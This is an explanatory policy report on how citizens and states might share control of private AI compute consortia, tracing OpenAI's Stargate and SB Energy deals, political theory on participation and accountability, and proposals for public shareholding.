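# Democratic and multilateral governance of AI infrastructure: how the public and other states could share control of a private compute consortium

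## What a private compute consortium is and who decides in it

Proposals for democratic and multilateral governance of AI infrastructure would give citizens, or several states acting together, a share of control over the compute used for advanced AI. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and running the model means using it to answer users' requests. Both happen in data centres, which are buildings full of servers, and private companies own most of the large ones.

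Those companies now often build in groups. A compute consortium is several companies or funds that jointly finance, build or operate AI data centres, either through one joint company or through a set of linked contracts. The two forms can look the same in a press release, but the difference matters for giving the public a say. A public representative could in principle sit on a joint company's board of directors, whereas linked contracts have no board, only signatories.

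### Why companies share the cost

Engineers measure a data centre by the electricity it draws, and the biggest new campuses draw a gigawatt or more, about the demand of a million homes. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled data centre finances in different countries and found that computing equipment accounts for the large majority of capital spending. This equipment costs about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour makes little difference to the total cost.

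A data centre in Milam County, Texas, gives an idea of the costs involved. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, is building it for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The research group Epoch AI tracks such projects through satellite images and company filings. Its *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) projects a cost of $32.5 billion for 857 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent in computing power to roughly 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is about $38 million a megawatt. In June 2025 SB Energy was planning a $3 billion data centre in the county, according to The Real Deal's *SB Energy’s $3B data center bet wants tenants for tax breaks* (2025). The plan may have grown since then, but much of the gap is presumably the cost of chips, which property developers' budgets tend to leave out.

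A company with the income of Google or Microsoft can pay for several such campuses by itself. OpenAI has made commitments on a similar scale without the cash flow to match, as the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) pointed out, so it needs other people's money. It also needs other people's land and grid connections, because delay is expensive. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, above 5 per cent of its total value. Scaled up in proportion to the Milam County campus, a one-year delay would cost more than $4 billion. The scaling is crude, but developers will certainly consider a cost of that order, so anyone who proposes a public vote or a longer hearing has to consider it too.

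### Who does what in a data-centre deal

Seven roles recur, and one company often fills several. The land and building owner finds the site, arranges the grid connection, builds the halls and collects rent. The chip owner buys the servers and may be the landlord, the tenant or someone else.

Lenders usually provide much of the money for a data centre, and they lend against the tenant's promise to pay. SB Energy's campus in Austin is a small example. In May 2026 the law firm Milbank (2026) announced that the company had sold high-yield notes to institutional investors to finance a data centre there with 50 megawatts of computing load. A tenant had already taken all of it on a long "triple-net" lease, under which the tenant pays taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. According to the company's stock-market filing, the tenant is an affiliate of SoftBank, SB Energy's parent, and the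 rent over the first 15 years should come to about $2.5 billion (Haaland (2026), *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center*). Lenders have no vote at shareholders' meetings, but they can refuse to lend, and a refusal can decide more than a vote does, as OpenAI later found.

A cloud operator runs the servers and sells computing time on them; Oracle does this for OpenAI. The long-term tenant leases the capacity, commonly for 15 or 20 years. The AI developer trains and runs the models. At the Milam County site, OpenAI is both tenant and developer. Where a cloud company rents the building and resells the computing, the cloud company is the tenant, and the developer has no contract with the landlord.

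The last role is the sovereign investor, a state that invests through a fund. In OpenAI's case the fund is Abu Dhabi's MGX, and the company courts other governments through its OpenAI for Countries programme.

### Stargate: from joint company to brand name

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a plan that might require $5 trillion to $7 trillion, mainly to make more AI chips. Investors would pay for new chip factories, existing chipmakers would run them, and OpenAI would be a large customer. The plan also involved power supply. Worldwide chip sales in 2023 were about $527 billion, so $7 trillion equalled about thirteen years of sales. The estimate came from an unnamed source and OpenAI never published a budget, so calls to democratise the "$7 trillion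 plan" refer to an unconfirmed figure.

In January 2025, OpenAI and SoftBank announced a project a tenth the size of the lower figure, for data centres instead. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described Stargate as a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, was to be chairman. As announced, Stargate was a consortium in the strict sense, with owners, a chairman and a division of labour.

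Stargate did not last long in that form. In The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, a February 2026 summary of reporting by The Information, three people involved describe a joint venture that had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres. The partners had disagreed over responsibilities and how to structure the venture. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centres, but lenders would not back billion-dollar projects for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business. After that, it went back to Oracle and SoftBank, one at a time. All three companies declined to comment, so the account of the dispute rests on anonymous insiders. The contracts OpenAI has announced are bilateral, which fits the insiders' account.

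Oracle's contract came first, in July 2025. It covered 4.5 gigawatts across several American sites, with Oracle and OpenAI sharing overruns and savings, according to The Information. OpenAI's argument with SoftBank ended in a compromise over Milam County, under which SoftBank's energy arm, SB Energy, would develop and own the campus, and OpenAI would control the design and sign the long lease. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that it had chosen SB Energy to build and operate the site, had signed a lease for 1.2 gigawatts and would contribute its own data-centre design.

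By April 2026, "Stargate" was mostly a label. A person close to the matter told the Financial Times, in a report relayed by Exame, that they no longer knew what the name meant. OpenAI was using it for separate deals with Oracle, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, CoreWeave and others, together worth more than $1 trillion. The Oracle deal alone was worth an estimated $300 billion over five years. Microsoft had taken over capacity that the venture had given up in Abilene, Texas, and Narvik, Norway. OpenAI responded that it had secured more than 8 gigawatts and was ahead of its original schedule. These accounts can both be true, since OpenAI got its computing capacity while the joint company declined.

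The biggest contract under this arrangement followed on 17 August 2026, for a campus on the grounds of a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio. The 10 gigawatts in headlines such as Deutscher's (2026) *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* refer to the power supply. OpenAI (2026) put the computing load at about 8 gigawatts and the term at 20 years. The deal consists of 17 separate leases, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* (2026). SB Energy builds, owns and operates the campus, which will hold only Nvidia hardware. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's loss, up to $105 billion, if OpenAI pulls out, no other tenant appears and SB Energy has to sell. That makes Nvidia a guarantor, an eighth role that the older deals lacked.

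The US Department of Energy controls part of the land, and the US government will own the 9.2-gigawatt gas plant that another SoftBank affiliate is developing next door, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy’s IPO filing* (2026). None of the companies has announced any role for the government in running the computers.

Construction is well behind the contracts. When SB Energy filed for a stock-market listing at the start of September 2026, it had no data centre in operation. The Ohio site should deliver its first 800 megawatts in 2028, and Epoch AI expects the Milam County site to be complete by the end of that year. The listing may slip to December or into 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

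Other consortia have kept the older, simpler form of a single company with one majority owner. In May 2026 Google and the investment firm Blackstone announced a joint venture that will rent out computing on Google's own chips. Blackstone is putting in $5 billion of equity to build about 500 megawatts by 2027, and Verdict expects it to hold the majority, with debt bringing the total to perhaps $25 billion. The venture will own the data centres, networks and chips, and a long-time Google executive will run it. Lenders and large customers will set conditions here too, and the venture depends on Google for its chips. Still, a government that wanted a board seat or a veto over some decisions would have one company to approach.

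### Eight decisions, and who makes them in Milam County

Participation in a data centre can be tested only by looking at specific decisions. Eight decisions cover most of what the public or another state might want to influence, and in Milam County different people make them.

1. Where to build. SB Energy decided this. It had its site before it had a tenant. Texas counties typically cannot block a development as a city with zoning powers can, which officials in another rural county learned when residents there fought eight proposed data centres, the subject of Salon's *Officials powerless to stop 8 new data centers* (2026). What Milam County could do was approve a reinvestment zone, the first step towards tax relief, and hold back the relief itself until a tenant signed. That is a lever of some size. For a different data centre, Riot Rockdale, the county's commissioners granted a 75 per cent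 cut in property tax for ten years, with one vote against, the local station KXXV reported.

2. Who pays and owns. Mostly SoftBank, which controls SB Energy. In January 2026 SoftBank and OpenAI each invested $500 million in the company, and the asset manager Ares took $800 million of preferred shares, which pay out ahead of ordinary ones. Even if all $1.8 billion went to this one campus, it would cover about a twentieth of Epoch AI's projected cost, so most of the money has to come from lenders and from whoever buys the chips. Who that is remains unclear: Epoch AI lists SoftBank as the chips' owner while giving the hardware itself as unknown.

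3. Power and water. The companies share this one with the state of Texas. OpenAI and SB Energy say that they have designed the campus to use little water and plan to build new generating capacity for it. Under a Texas law, Senate Bill 6, any site drawing 75 megawatts or more has to follow special rules for joining the grid, according to the anonymous Compute Law Blog, and Milam County's 1.2 gigawatts is sixteen times that. The state also issues permits for on-site gas plants. In November 2026 it allowed 620 gas engines at another OpenAI campus, in Shackelford County. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data-centre permits, but she conceded that she could not stop projects that already have theirs, as Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* recounts. The state's say is real, then, but a good deal of it runs out once the permit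 is signed.

4. Design and chips. OpenAI controls the design; that was its half of the compromise with SoftBank. It presumably has the main say over the chips as well, though neither company has said whose they will be.

5. Who gets the capacity. OpenAI. It has leased the 1.2 gigawatts and can divide them between training new models and serving customers.

6. What it may be used for. OpenAI again, by default. The January announcement contains no terms on permitted uses. A commercial lease will normally forbid breaking the law, and beyond that the limits are whatever OpenAI's own policies and the general law happen to be.

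7. When to pause or shut down. The announcement has nothing on this either. OpenAI can stop its own calculations whenever it likes, probably while still owing rent. SB Energy operates the site and so has its hands on the switches, but it would be an odd lease that let a landlord cut off a paying tenant because the tenant's model looked dangerous. No public body has an announced part in the decision.

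8. Who receives the profit. SB Energy's shareholders get the rent, SoftBank above all, and OpenAI keeps what it earns from its models. OpenAI also profits from its own landlord. For becoming the anchor tenant it received warrants, which are rights to buy SB Energy shares on set terms, and these were worth $5.5 billion at the end of June 2026. SB Energy treats them as a discount on OpenAI's payments, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. The county gets property tax, less any relief it grants.

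SoftBank will remain SB Energy's controlling owner after the listing, while an OpenAI affiliate will hold an indirect stake of more than 5 per cent and Nvidia's new shares will carry no votes, according to Teleborsa's *SB Energy presenta domanda di IPO negli USA* (2026). But OpenAI, as the tenant, decides what the machines are used for and when they stop. SB Energy also told investors that it was "substantially dependent" on OpenAI as both tenant and shareholder, according to Mint's *SB Energy heads for IPO*, so it is unlikely to strongly oppose OpenAI's decisions.

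### No single board to sit on

If the US government had insisted on a public director at Stargate in January 2025, that director would a year later have been helping to oversee a company with no employees, while the decisions were made in contracts between OpenAI and Oracle and between OpenAI and SoftBank. A seat on SB Energy's board would give the public a voice on sites, ownership and some of the power supply, but very little on how the compute is used. A seat on OpenAI's board would give it a voice on use, but very little on the rest. Neither seat would give the public a say over the lenders or Nvidia, whose guarantee does much to make the Ohio campus possible.

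I think control over use is less scattered than this suggests, because OpenAI is the customer in Milam, Pike and Shackelford Counties. Giving the public a say in that one company would affect how all three sites are used, which is a reason to take OpenAI's own governance seriously. But that influence lasts at a site only while OpenAI is the customer there. When the venture gave up its expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took the space. A promise the public had obtained from OpenAI about that capacity would not have bound Microsoft, whereas a condition in the land title, the permit or the grid connection would have. Such a condition, however, would not have covered the work OpenAI moved elsewhere.

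## Who the public is, and what participation, control and accountability mean

For the data center campus in Milam County, Texas, "the public" could mean the residents who will live beside it, everyone who shares the Texas power grid with it, or ChatGPT users as far away as Nairobi. Proposals for public control often shift between these groups. They also often conflate participation, such as a hearing, with control, such as a veto, and accountability, such as a fine. A group can have any one of these without the other two.

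### Three powers that come apart

A group participates in a decision when the decision-maker informs it, consults it or gives it a vote beforehand. The group has control when it can make, block or reverse the decision. Decision-makers are accountable when they must report and justify their conduct to someone who can penalize them. A binding referendum gives the public both participation and control, while an advisory referendum gives it only participation.

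If a developer held three evenings of hearings in a town, answered every question and then built what it had planned all along, the town would have participated but controlled nothing. A state fund with one special share that lets it forbid the sale of the campus to a foreign buyer would control that decision, even if it attended no meetings and nobody asked its opinion on anything else. A safety regulator that can only fine the operator after an accident has no part in the decision to run the machines and cannot reverse it, but the operator has to answer to it.

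The regulator's power differs from the fund's mainly in its timing. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe accountability as a right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them and impose sanctions if they have not. All of this happens after the fact. Impeachment is therefore a form of accountability, whereas the American president's veto is a check, because it stops a law in advance. Fear of a penalty can also restrain people beforehand, but it is a poor substitute for a veto where the harm would be irreversible, so control matters more for the decision to pause or shut down than for, say, a badly run tender.

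*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sets out the best-known scale of participation, sorting US federal anti-poverty and urban programmes of the 1960s onto eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials "educate" or "cure" citizens and call it participation. Informing, consultation and placation let people hear, speak and advise, but officials keep the right to decide. In a partnership citizens can negotiate, and with delegated power or citizen control they hold most of the seats or run the programme. At one meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials told 300 residents that the meeting was an example of participation in planning, then called for a show of hands on whether they favoured a health clinic.

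Consultation does sometimes change decisions. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shops gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents could not have insisted on this, but the planners listened to what they knew about the shops.

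In this report's terms, every rung of Arnstein's ladder up to placation is participation without control, and control begins at partnership. Accountability has no rung of its own because Arnstein ranked influence over the outcome, and a regulator who steps in afterwards has none. She also warned that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. In Milam County, for example, the commissioners could withhold tax relief until a tenant signed, which is roughly partnership, while an ordinary resident could at most speak at a hearing and vote in the next county election.

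Accountability also depends on who should judge those in power, and Grant and Keohane set out two answers. On the delegation model, the people who entrusted someone with power judge how that person uses it. On the participation model, the people affected by the power are the judges. In a national election the same voters fill both roles, but at the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, the two groups differ. The governments that fund the Bank control its board, and senior officials who badly antagonise the US government lose their jobs, but the poor people who live with the Bank's projects have no comparable power over it. So the Bank's officials can rightly feel closely supervised under the delegation model while campaigners rightly call them unaccountable under the participation model.

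A compute consortium is a harder case than the Bank because nobody delegated its power. Grant and Keohane point out that no body even remotely representative of the world's population authorised the creation of multinational firms. OpenAI could satisfy its investors and lenders on every point and still have no duty to explain its decisions to the student in Nairobi.

### The argument for a public say

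The case for giving outsiders a say in a private venture has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People should have a say in decisions that affect their basic interests.
2. Decisions about compute affect people's basic interests.
3. Markets and ordinary law do not give those people a say.
4. So some further arrangement should give them one.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is only that people should have a say, and proper consultation could be enough for that. An argument for a public veto needs another premise, for instance that the companies will ignore advice they are free to ignore, or that some of the possible harm is permanent.

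Few people reject the principle that those affected by a decision should have a say in it, but it is hard to know where to set the limit. The American political theorist Robert Dahl thought that something close to this principle was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. Fung and Gray recount in *The All-Affected Principle* that he also quoted a friend in Latin America who had said, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to take part in American elections. Grant and Keohane similarly object that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could join the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and anyone affected by world interest rates could sit in at the Federal Reserve.

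The word "basic" is part of the reply to the OPEC objection, since a threat to someone's health, livelihood or safety supports a stronger claim than a higher petrol price. The other part is that people can have different degrees of influence. Besides the vote, Fung and Gray list the right to speak in a public council, representation by a union, and a legal duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect people. They also describe a more modest use of the principle, in which harm to people who have no influence over a decision is a reason to investigate, though the remedy may not be a vote. In this form, the principle withstands the OPEC objection but no longer determines who gets a vote.

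A sceptic about the premise on compute could argue that a data centre is a kind of warehouse. Its neighbours notice the power lines, but it affects people abroad only through a model, which would probably exist anyway because another company would take the space, as Microsoft did at Abilene. Compute may also matter less than its owners suppose. *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, cites the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as proof that developers can build highly capable models with less compute than many American laboratories use.

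This is a good objection to claims about a single campus. It is much weaker against claims about the total, because what companies train with all their capacity, whom they serve and when they stop will matter to anyone the models reach. Few companies make those choices, and *Public AI* describes a small group that controls most of the leading models, the chips and the cloud systems that host them. OpenAI would find the sceptic's position awkward to adopt, because Altman called compute "the currency of the future" and perhaps the most precious commodity in the world (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). Compute decisions therefore affect basic interests, but different decisions affect different people. Power and water matter to the neighbours, use and shutdown matter to people far away, and the choice of chips matters to hardly anyone outside the industry.

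Defenders of the present arrangement argue that people already have a say. Customers can leave, investors can sell, and voters elect the legislatures that write the law on power, planning and safety. Markets do constrain companies. Lenders, for example, ended OpenAI's attempt to build its own data centres. Grant and Keohane count the market among seven kinds of accountability in world politics. The other six are discipline within an organisation, supervision by states, control of funding, the courts, judgement by peer organisations, and public reputation.

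Shareholders, bondholders and consumers hold a firm to account through the market, but a family whose electricity bill rises because of a data centre campus may be none of these. Lenders assess whether OpenAI can repay them, which does not show whether its models are safe. People outside these groups can also put pressure on a firm by damaging its reputation. In the late 1990s, activists attacked Nike over pay and conditions at its contractors' factories, although the company had not necessarily broken any law. Such pressure probably works best on brands that shoppers can easily drop, so it may work less well on data centres, which consumers do not choose.

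The defenders have a strong legal case about American voters. Congress could regulate every campus in the country, and if it chooses not to, voters can fault their representatives but can't say they lack a right. A Texas county that cannot zone its own land is worse off. People abroad are worse off still, and Grant and Keohane warn that domestic democracy can work against them, because a government may answer to its own citizens at the expense of people elsewhere.

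### Everyone affected, or everyone the rules bind

Political theorists have two main rules for deciding who belongs in an electorate. Under the all-affected rule, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that the result can't be used to choose the voters, because whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and which option wins depends on who votes. He therefore proposes including everyone the decision might possibly affect, which comes close to giving everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on almost everything.

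*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading of the rule as the only coherent one, but objects that, read this way, a principle meant to set the boundaries of an electorate sets none. It also argues that the rule can exclude people, since someone with no interest at stake loses the vote, and that if people get votes because of their interests, it is far from obvious that those votes should be equal.

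The narrower all-subjected rule holds that those who must obey the rules should have a say in making them. This fits elections within a state fairly well, although, as Goodin noted, some laws also bind foreigners who had no part in making them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, rebuilt the rule in what they thought was its most credible form but still found serious difficulties. They suggested treating it as a subset of the all-affected rule. Anyone bound by a law is also affected by it. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, objects that the narrower rule remains tied to the project of democratising nation-states.

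"Subjected" is harder to apply to a private campus. OpenAI writes no laws, but its terms of use bind its users everywhere. Because a user can close an account much more easily than a resident can leave Texas, the comparison below counts people as subjected only if the public law governing the Milam County campus also binds them.

| Group | How the campus reaches them | All affected | All subjected |
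|---|---|---|---|
| County residents | Land, water, noise, local tax | Yes, almost certainly | Yes, to county and Texas law |
| Electricity customers on the Texas grid | Bills and reliability | Probably | Yes, to the state's rules for large sites |
| American voters | Federal policy, and the models | Yes | Yes, to federal law |
| Foreign users | A service OpenAI can change or withdraw | Yes | Mostly no, only to OpenAI's terms |
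| People abroad who never use the models | Jobs, fraud, accidents | Possibly | No |

Both rules include the groups inside the United States but differ on everyone else. This matters most for decisions about use and shutdown, which have the widest effects abroad and which OpenAI makes more or less alone. Whether people who never use the models have a claim also depends on whether any interest counts or only especially significant ones, and on whether a decision must actually, probably or possibly affect them, two questions that Angell and Huseby (2020) raise in *The All Affected Principle*. For example, someone in Lagos whom a scammer might one day defraud using a model trained in Texas has a claim only if being possibly affected is enough.

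Equal votes for everyone affected would give Milam County almost no say over the site. Its roughly 25,000 residents would cast about three votes in every million in a global vote of 8.2 billion people. For the county to match the rest of the world, each resident's vote would have to weigh more than 300,000 times as much as anyone else's. Separate electorates for separate decisions make more sense. The county could have a say on the site, the grid's customers on the power supply, and some international body on use and shutdown. Dahl used the tendency to have different electorates for different decisions to explain why the New York metropolitan region had 1,467 distinct political entities, though he found it troubling that neighbours in the same city might have a vote on one matter and none on another. Few parents seem to mind that only they and the teachers belong to the parent–teacher association.

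### States or stakeholders

People abroad could have a say through their governments or more directly. In a multilateral arrangement, several states run something jointly under agreed rules. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses the political scientist John Ruggie's definition, in which three or more states coordinate their relations under general principles that apply to a whole class of actions. In a multi-stakeholder arrangement, companies, governments and civil groups run something together, usually without formal voting by states. Abu Dhabi's stake in Stargate through its fund MGX is neither multilateral nor multi-stakeholder, because it is one investment by one state.

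Natorski found that in AI bodies with a multi-stakeholder component, stakeholders mostly participate by being consulted, while states keep control of decisions. More than 2,000 delegates took part in the first summit on military AI, in The Hague in 2023, but the Dutch government prepared and negotiated the joint text before the summit opened. When the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, wrote its AI convention, governments negotiated the most sensitive part behind closed doors at the request of the United States.

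A multilateral compute body would therefore represent foreign users only as well as their governments do, so it would represent Norwegians much better than people living under a dictatorship. Seats for civil groups would bypass the dictator, but nobody elects those groups either. World Bank officials make the same complaint about the campaigners who criticise them.

### Altman's pledges and Guerreschi's proposal

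In March 2023, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Altman described a dream scenario in which every person on Earth would deliberate, in something like the US Constitutional Convention, about where to set the limits on AI systems. Countries and users could then set their own rules within those limits. He was talking about how models should behave, not who should own OpenAI or its computers. He called the process "impractical as stated" but wanted something close to it. Asked whether OpenAI could hand the job over, he said no. He thought that telling the United Nations to do it and accepting the result would not work, and that OpenAI would have to stay heavily involved.

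In June 2023 Altman went further, telling a conference that governance of the technology "belongs to humanity as a whole", that nobody should trust one company or one person with it, and that OpenAI's board could fire him (Fast Company Middle East, *Sam Altman*). Earlier that month he had ruled out a stock-market listing for the time being, because a company developing superintelligence might make decisions that public investors would "view very strangely" (Shin 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*). The two positions are compatible, since stock-market investors are a small part of humanity. But the decision to keep those investors out took effect at once, with no date set for handing power to humanity.

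*What Sam Altman said about AI the day before OpenAI ousted him* (Mollman, 2023) reports his suggestion that "collective global supervision" and some collective decision-making might be right once a model could match the output of a whole company, then a country, then the world. The board's power to fire him was the one check he had offered as a reason for confidence. The board used that power, but the check failed in practice because he soon returned, after nearly all the staff had threatened to resign.

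Rufo Guerreschi, president of the Trustless Computing Association, was the first to join these pledges to a compute consortium, in a proposal made a few days after the Wall Street Journal reported the $7 trillion chip plan. Guerreschi (2024), in *Can OpenAI's "$7 trillion plan" become the seed of a global, federal*, argued that the plan could be extremely beneficial, but only if OpenAI credibly began to put it under multilateral and participatory control within months. Otherwise, he argued, it would spur China and Nvidia's shareholders to race harder and leave some 190 other states hoping for handouts. He put great weight on the founding process, arguing that the Leninist idea that a vanguard could seize power first and build democracy later had never worked. He conceded that the victors of the Second World War had designed democracies for Japan and West Germany from outside, but thought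 that this could not be repeated for the whole world.

In March, Guerreschi added detail in *Building a democratic global governance of AI through a public-private consortium* (2024). He proposed a consortium that would have to stay open to all states and firms on equal terms and would include an international safety agency. A coalition of varied states and civil groups would convene a global constituent assembly to found it. Governments would join partly because a shared chip supply would give them leverage over the superpowers. If OpenAI declined to take part, the coalition would build its own version, which might later merge with OpenAI's.

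In principle this would cover all eight decisions, and no other proposal of the time tied the $7 trillion plan to anything so ambitious. But Guerreschi presented Altman's convention remark as a call to found a federal intergovernmental organisation for AI, though Altman had been describing an impractical dream about rules for chatbots. Guerreschi also never reconciled equal terms for states with the plan's financing. The same March essay offers oil-rich states a major shareholding in the plan's clean-energy infrastructure in return for a binding promise to phase out carbon, so states might join on equal terms but own very unequal shares. Nor did he explain how the assembly's delegates would be chosen.

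Guerreschi planned a summit in Geneva for June 2024. In March he wrote that Altman's pledge sounded like an empty promise unless OpenAI turned it into a precise timetable. OpenAI set no such timetable, and no consortium on Guerreschi's terms exists. Stargate, as announced, had no procedure for other states to join, and the bilateral contracts that replaced it give them even less to join. The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King* had predicted a similar outcome, in which political leaders would impose change from above while companies gradually entrenched their systems.

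OpenAI experimented with public input on its models' behaviour. Altman's own thinking moved towards sharing out the proceeds. In a later interview, which eWeek summarised in *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, he floated giving every person on Earth an equal share of part of the world's compute, to use, sell or pool. That would change who gets the capacity and the profit, but the owners would still decide where to build and when to shut down.

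### Two meanings of "democratic AI"

OpenAI still uses the word "democratic", but in another sense. When it announced OpenAI for Countries in 2025, it promised to spread "democratic AI" in partnership with the US government. Goldman, in *OpenAI’s Stargate plans to sell ‘democratic AI’ to the world*, quotes the company's definition, under which people are free to choose how they work with AI and direct it, governments cannot use it to amass control, and a free market ensures competition. These liberal protections are worth having, but none of them gives voters or users any part in the eight decisions. OpenAI's phrase describes AI supplied by companies from democracies, with China as the implied alternative.

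In the other sense, democratic AI is AI that the public controls. *Public AI* calls for "mechanisms for collective decision-making and accountability" over the infrastructure, through public oversight, funding or production. It treats public control as a matter of degree, since most public projects will still depend on commercial chips and clouds. The Milam County campus could fully meet OpenAI's definition without the public having any control over what is trained there. A supercomputer that an elected government owns and directs would have a high degree of public control, but it might worry anyone who shares the concern in OpenAI's definition that governments will use AI to amass power.

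The difference matters most to the countries OpenAI is trying to recruit. The programme offers them data centres, a ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and national start-up funds. Goldman thought governments might have to align with certain American policies to gain access, and could lose some control over their own data and technology if OpenAI became the only way to get the most advanced AI. Buying "democratic AI" could then leave a country's voters with a parliament that has fewer decisions to make.

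## Public shareholding: government stakes, vetoes and citizen dividends

Citizens can also gain a stake in AI infrastructure if their government becomes part-owner of the companies that build or use it. Depending on their terms, the government's shares may carry income, votes or a veto, and it may hold one of these without the others. Income means dividends, plus any gain when the owner sells. Votes let shareholders elect directors and decide on mergers and changes to the company's charter. A veto lets one holder block specified decisions however everyone else votes. Governments usually get a veto through a special "golden share", which doesn't require them to own much of the company.

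Of the eight decisions in a data centre project, a right to income affects only who receives the profit. A veto covers whichever decisions the parties agree to list. Votes could in principle affect all eight, but mostly through the election of directors, so a shareholder with too few votes to elect a director has very little control.

### What the US government already holds

In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel agreed to give the US government about 10 per cent of its common stock for $8.9 billion. According to International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), $5.7 billion of this was unpaid grants already awarded to Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law subsidising American chip factories. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme for military chips. Days earlier President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to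 resign over past ties to China. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Trump said he personally suggested the stake to Tan.

The government's stake in Intel has done well as an investment. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 per cent by July 2026, during a general boom in chip stocks, which would make the holding worth more than $40 billion on paper. But the stake gives the government very little control. The government has no seat on Intel's board, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes, and agreed to vote with the board on most questions.

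At US Steel, by contrast, the government holds a golden share, which the company gave it in 2025 to win approval for a merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. According to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026), the share lets the government veto plant closures and certain other decisions. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that the government would block the plan. A shareholder with 10 per cent and a promise to vote with the board could not have stopped the plan.

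By November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had counted 41 companies in which the US government had taken or was seeking a stake. Of these deals, 15 had closed, 4 had closed in part, and 22 had been announced but not closed. Even a closed deal may give the government only warrants. The companies mostly supply minerals, magnets and chips. In February a Washington research group put the total commitment at about $10 billion, most of it for Intel.

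### OpenAI's 5 per cent

OpenAI's own proposals concentrate on income. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper it published in April 2026 and called "intentionally early and exploratory", suggests a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in other companies that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels explains the reasoning behind such funds in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. If machines take over much of today's paid work, the income will go to whoever owns the machines, and the richest tenth of Americans already own 93 per cent of shares.

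The paper left open where the fund's first assets would come from. Altman has separately proposed that companies above a certain size pay a yearly levy of 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares. If a company paid in new shares and the fund kept them all, the fund would own 1 − 1/1.025ⁿ of the company after *n* years. Its holding would be about 7 per cent after three years, already more than a single gift of 5 per cent would provide. It would reach about 22 per cent after ten years and about half the company after 28.

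In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested making a one-time donation of 5 per cent of its shares to the US government. The stake was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. The government would pay nothing for the shares, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Under the proposal, other American developers would contribute similar stakes to the same fund. Anthropic, Google and Meta were possible participants, but none had agreed. The talks were at an early stage, although OpenAI had first raised the idea with the White House more than a year before.

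The public would not get much from OpenAI alone. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, the rate in a rival bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a $42.6 billion fund would pay $2.13 billion, or about $6 for each of some 340 million US residents. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised money in November at that valuation, which would raise the payment to about $9. The gift would become significant only if the largest companies also contributed. The Fulcrum's opinion piece *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America’s Future?* estimates that 5 per cent of Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI together would be worth around $800 billion. At the same payout rate, each resident would receive about $118 a year.

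Accounts differ on how long the payments would last. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* describes a vehicle modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend. The Fulcrum's piece describes a fund that would sell all its shares over ten years. If its shares did not grow in value, an $800 billion fund would pay about $235 per person a year over that period. It would also lose any votes it had as it sold the shares.

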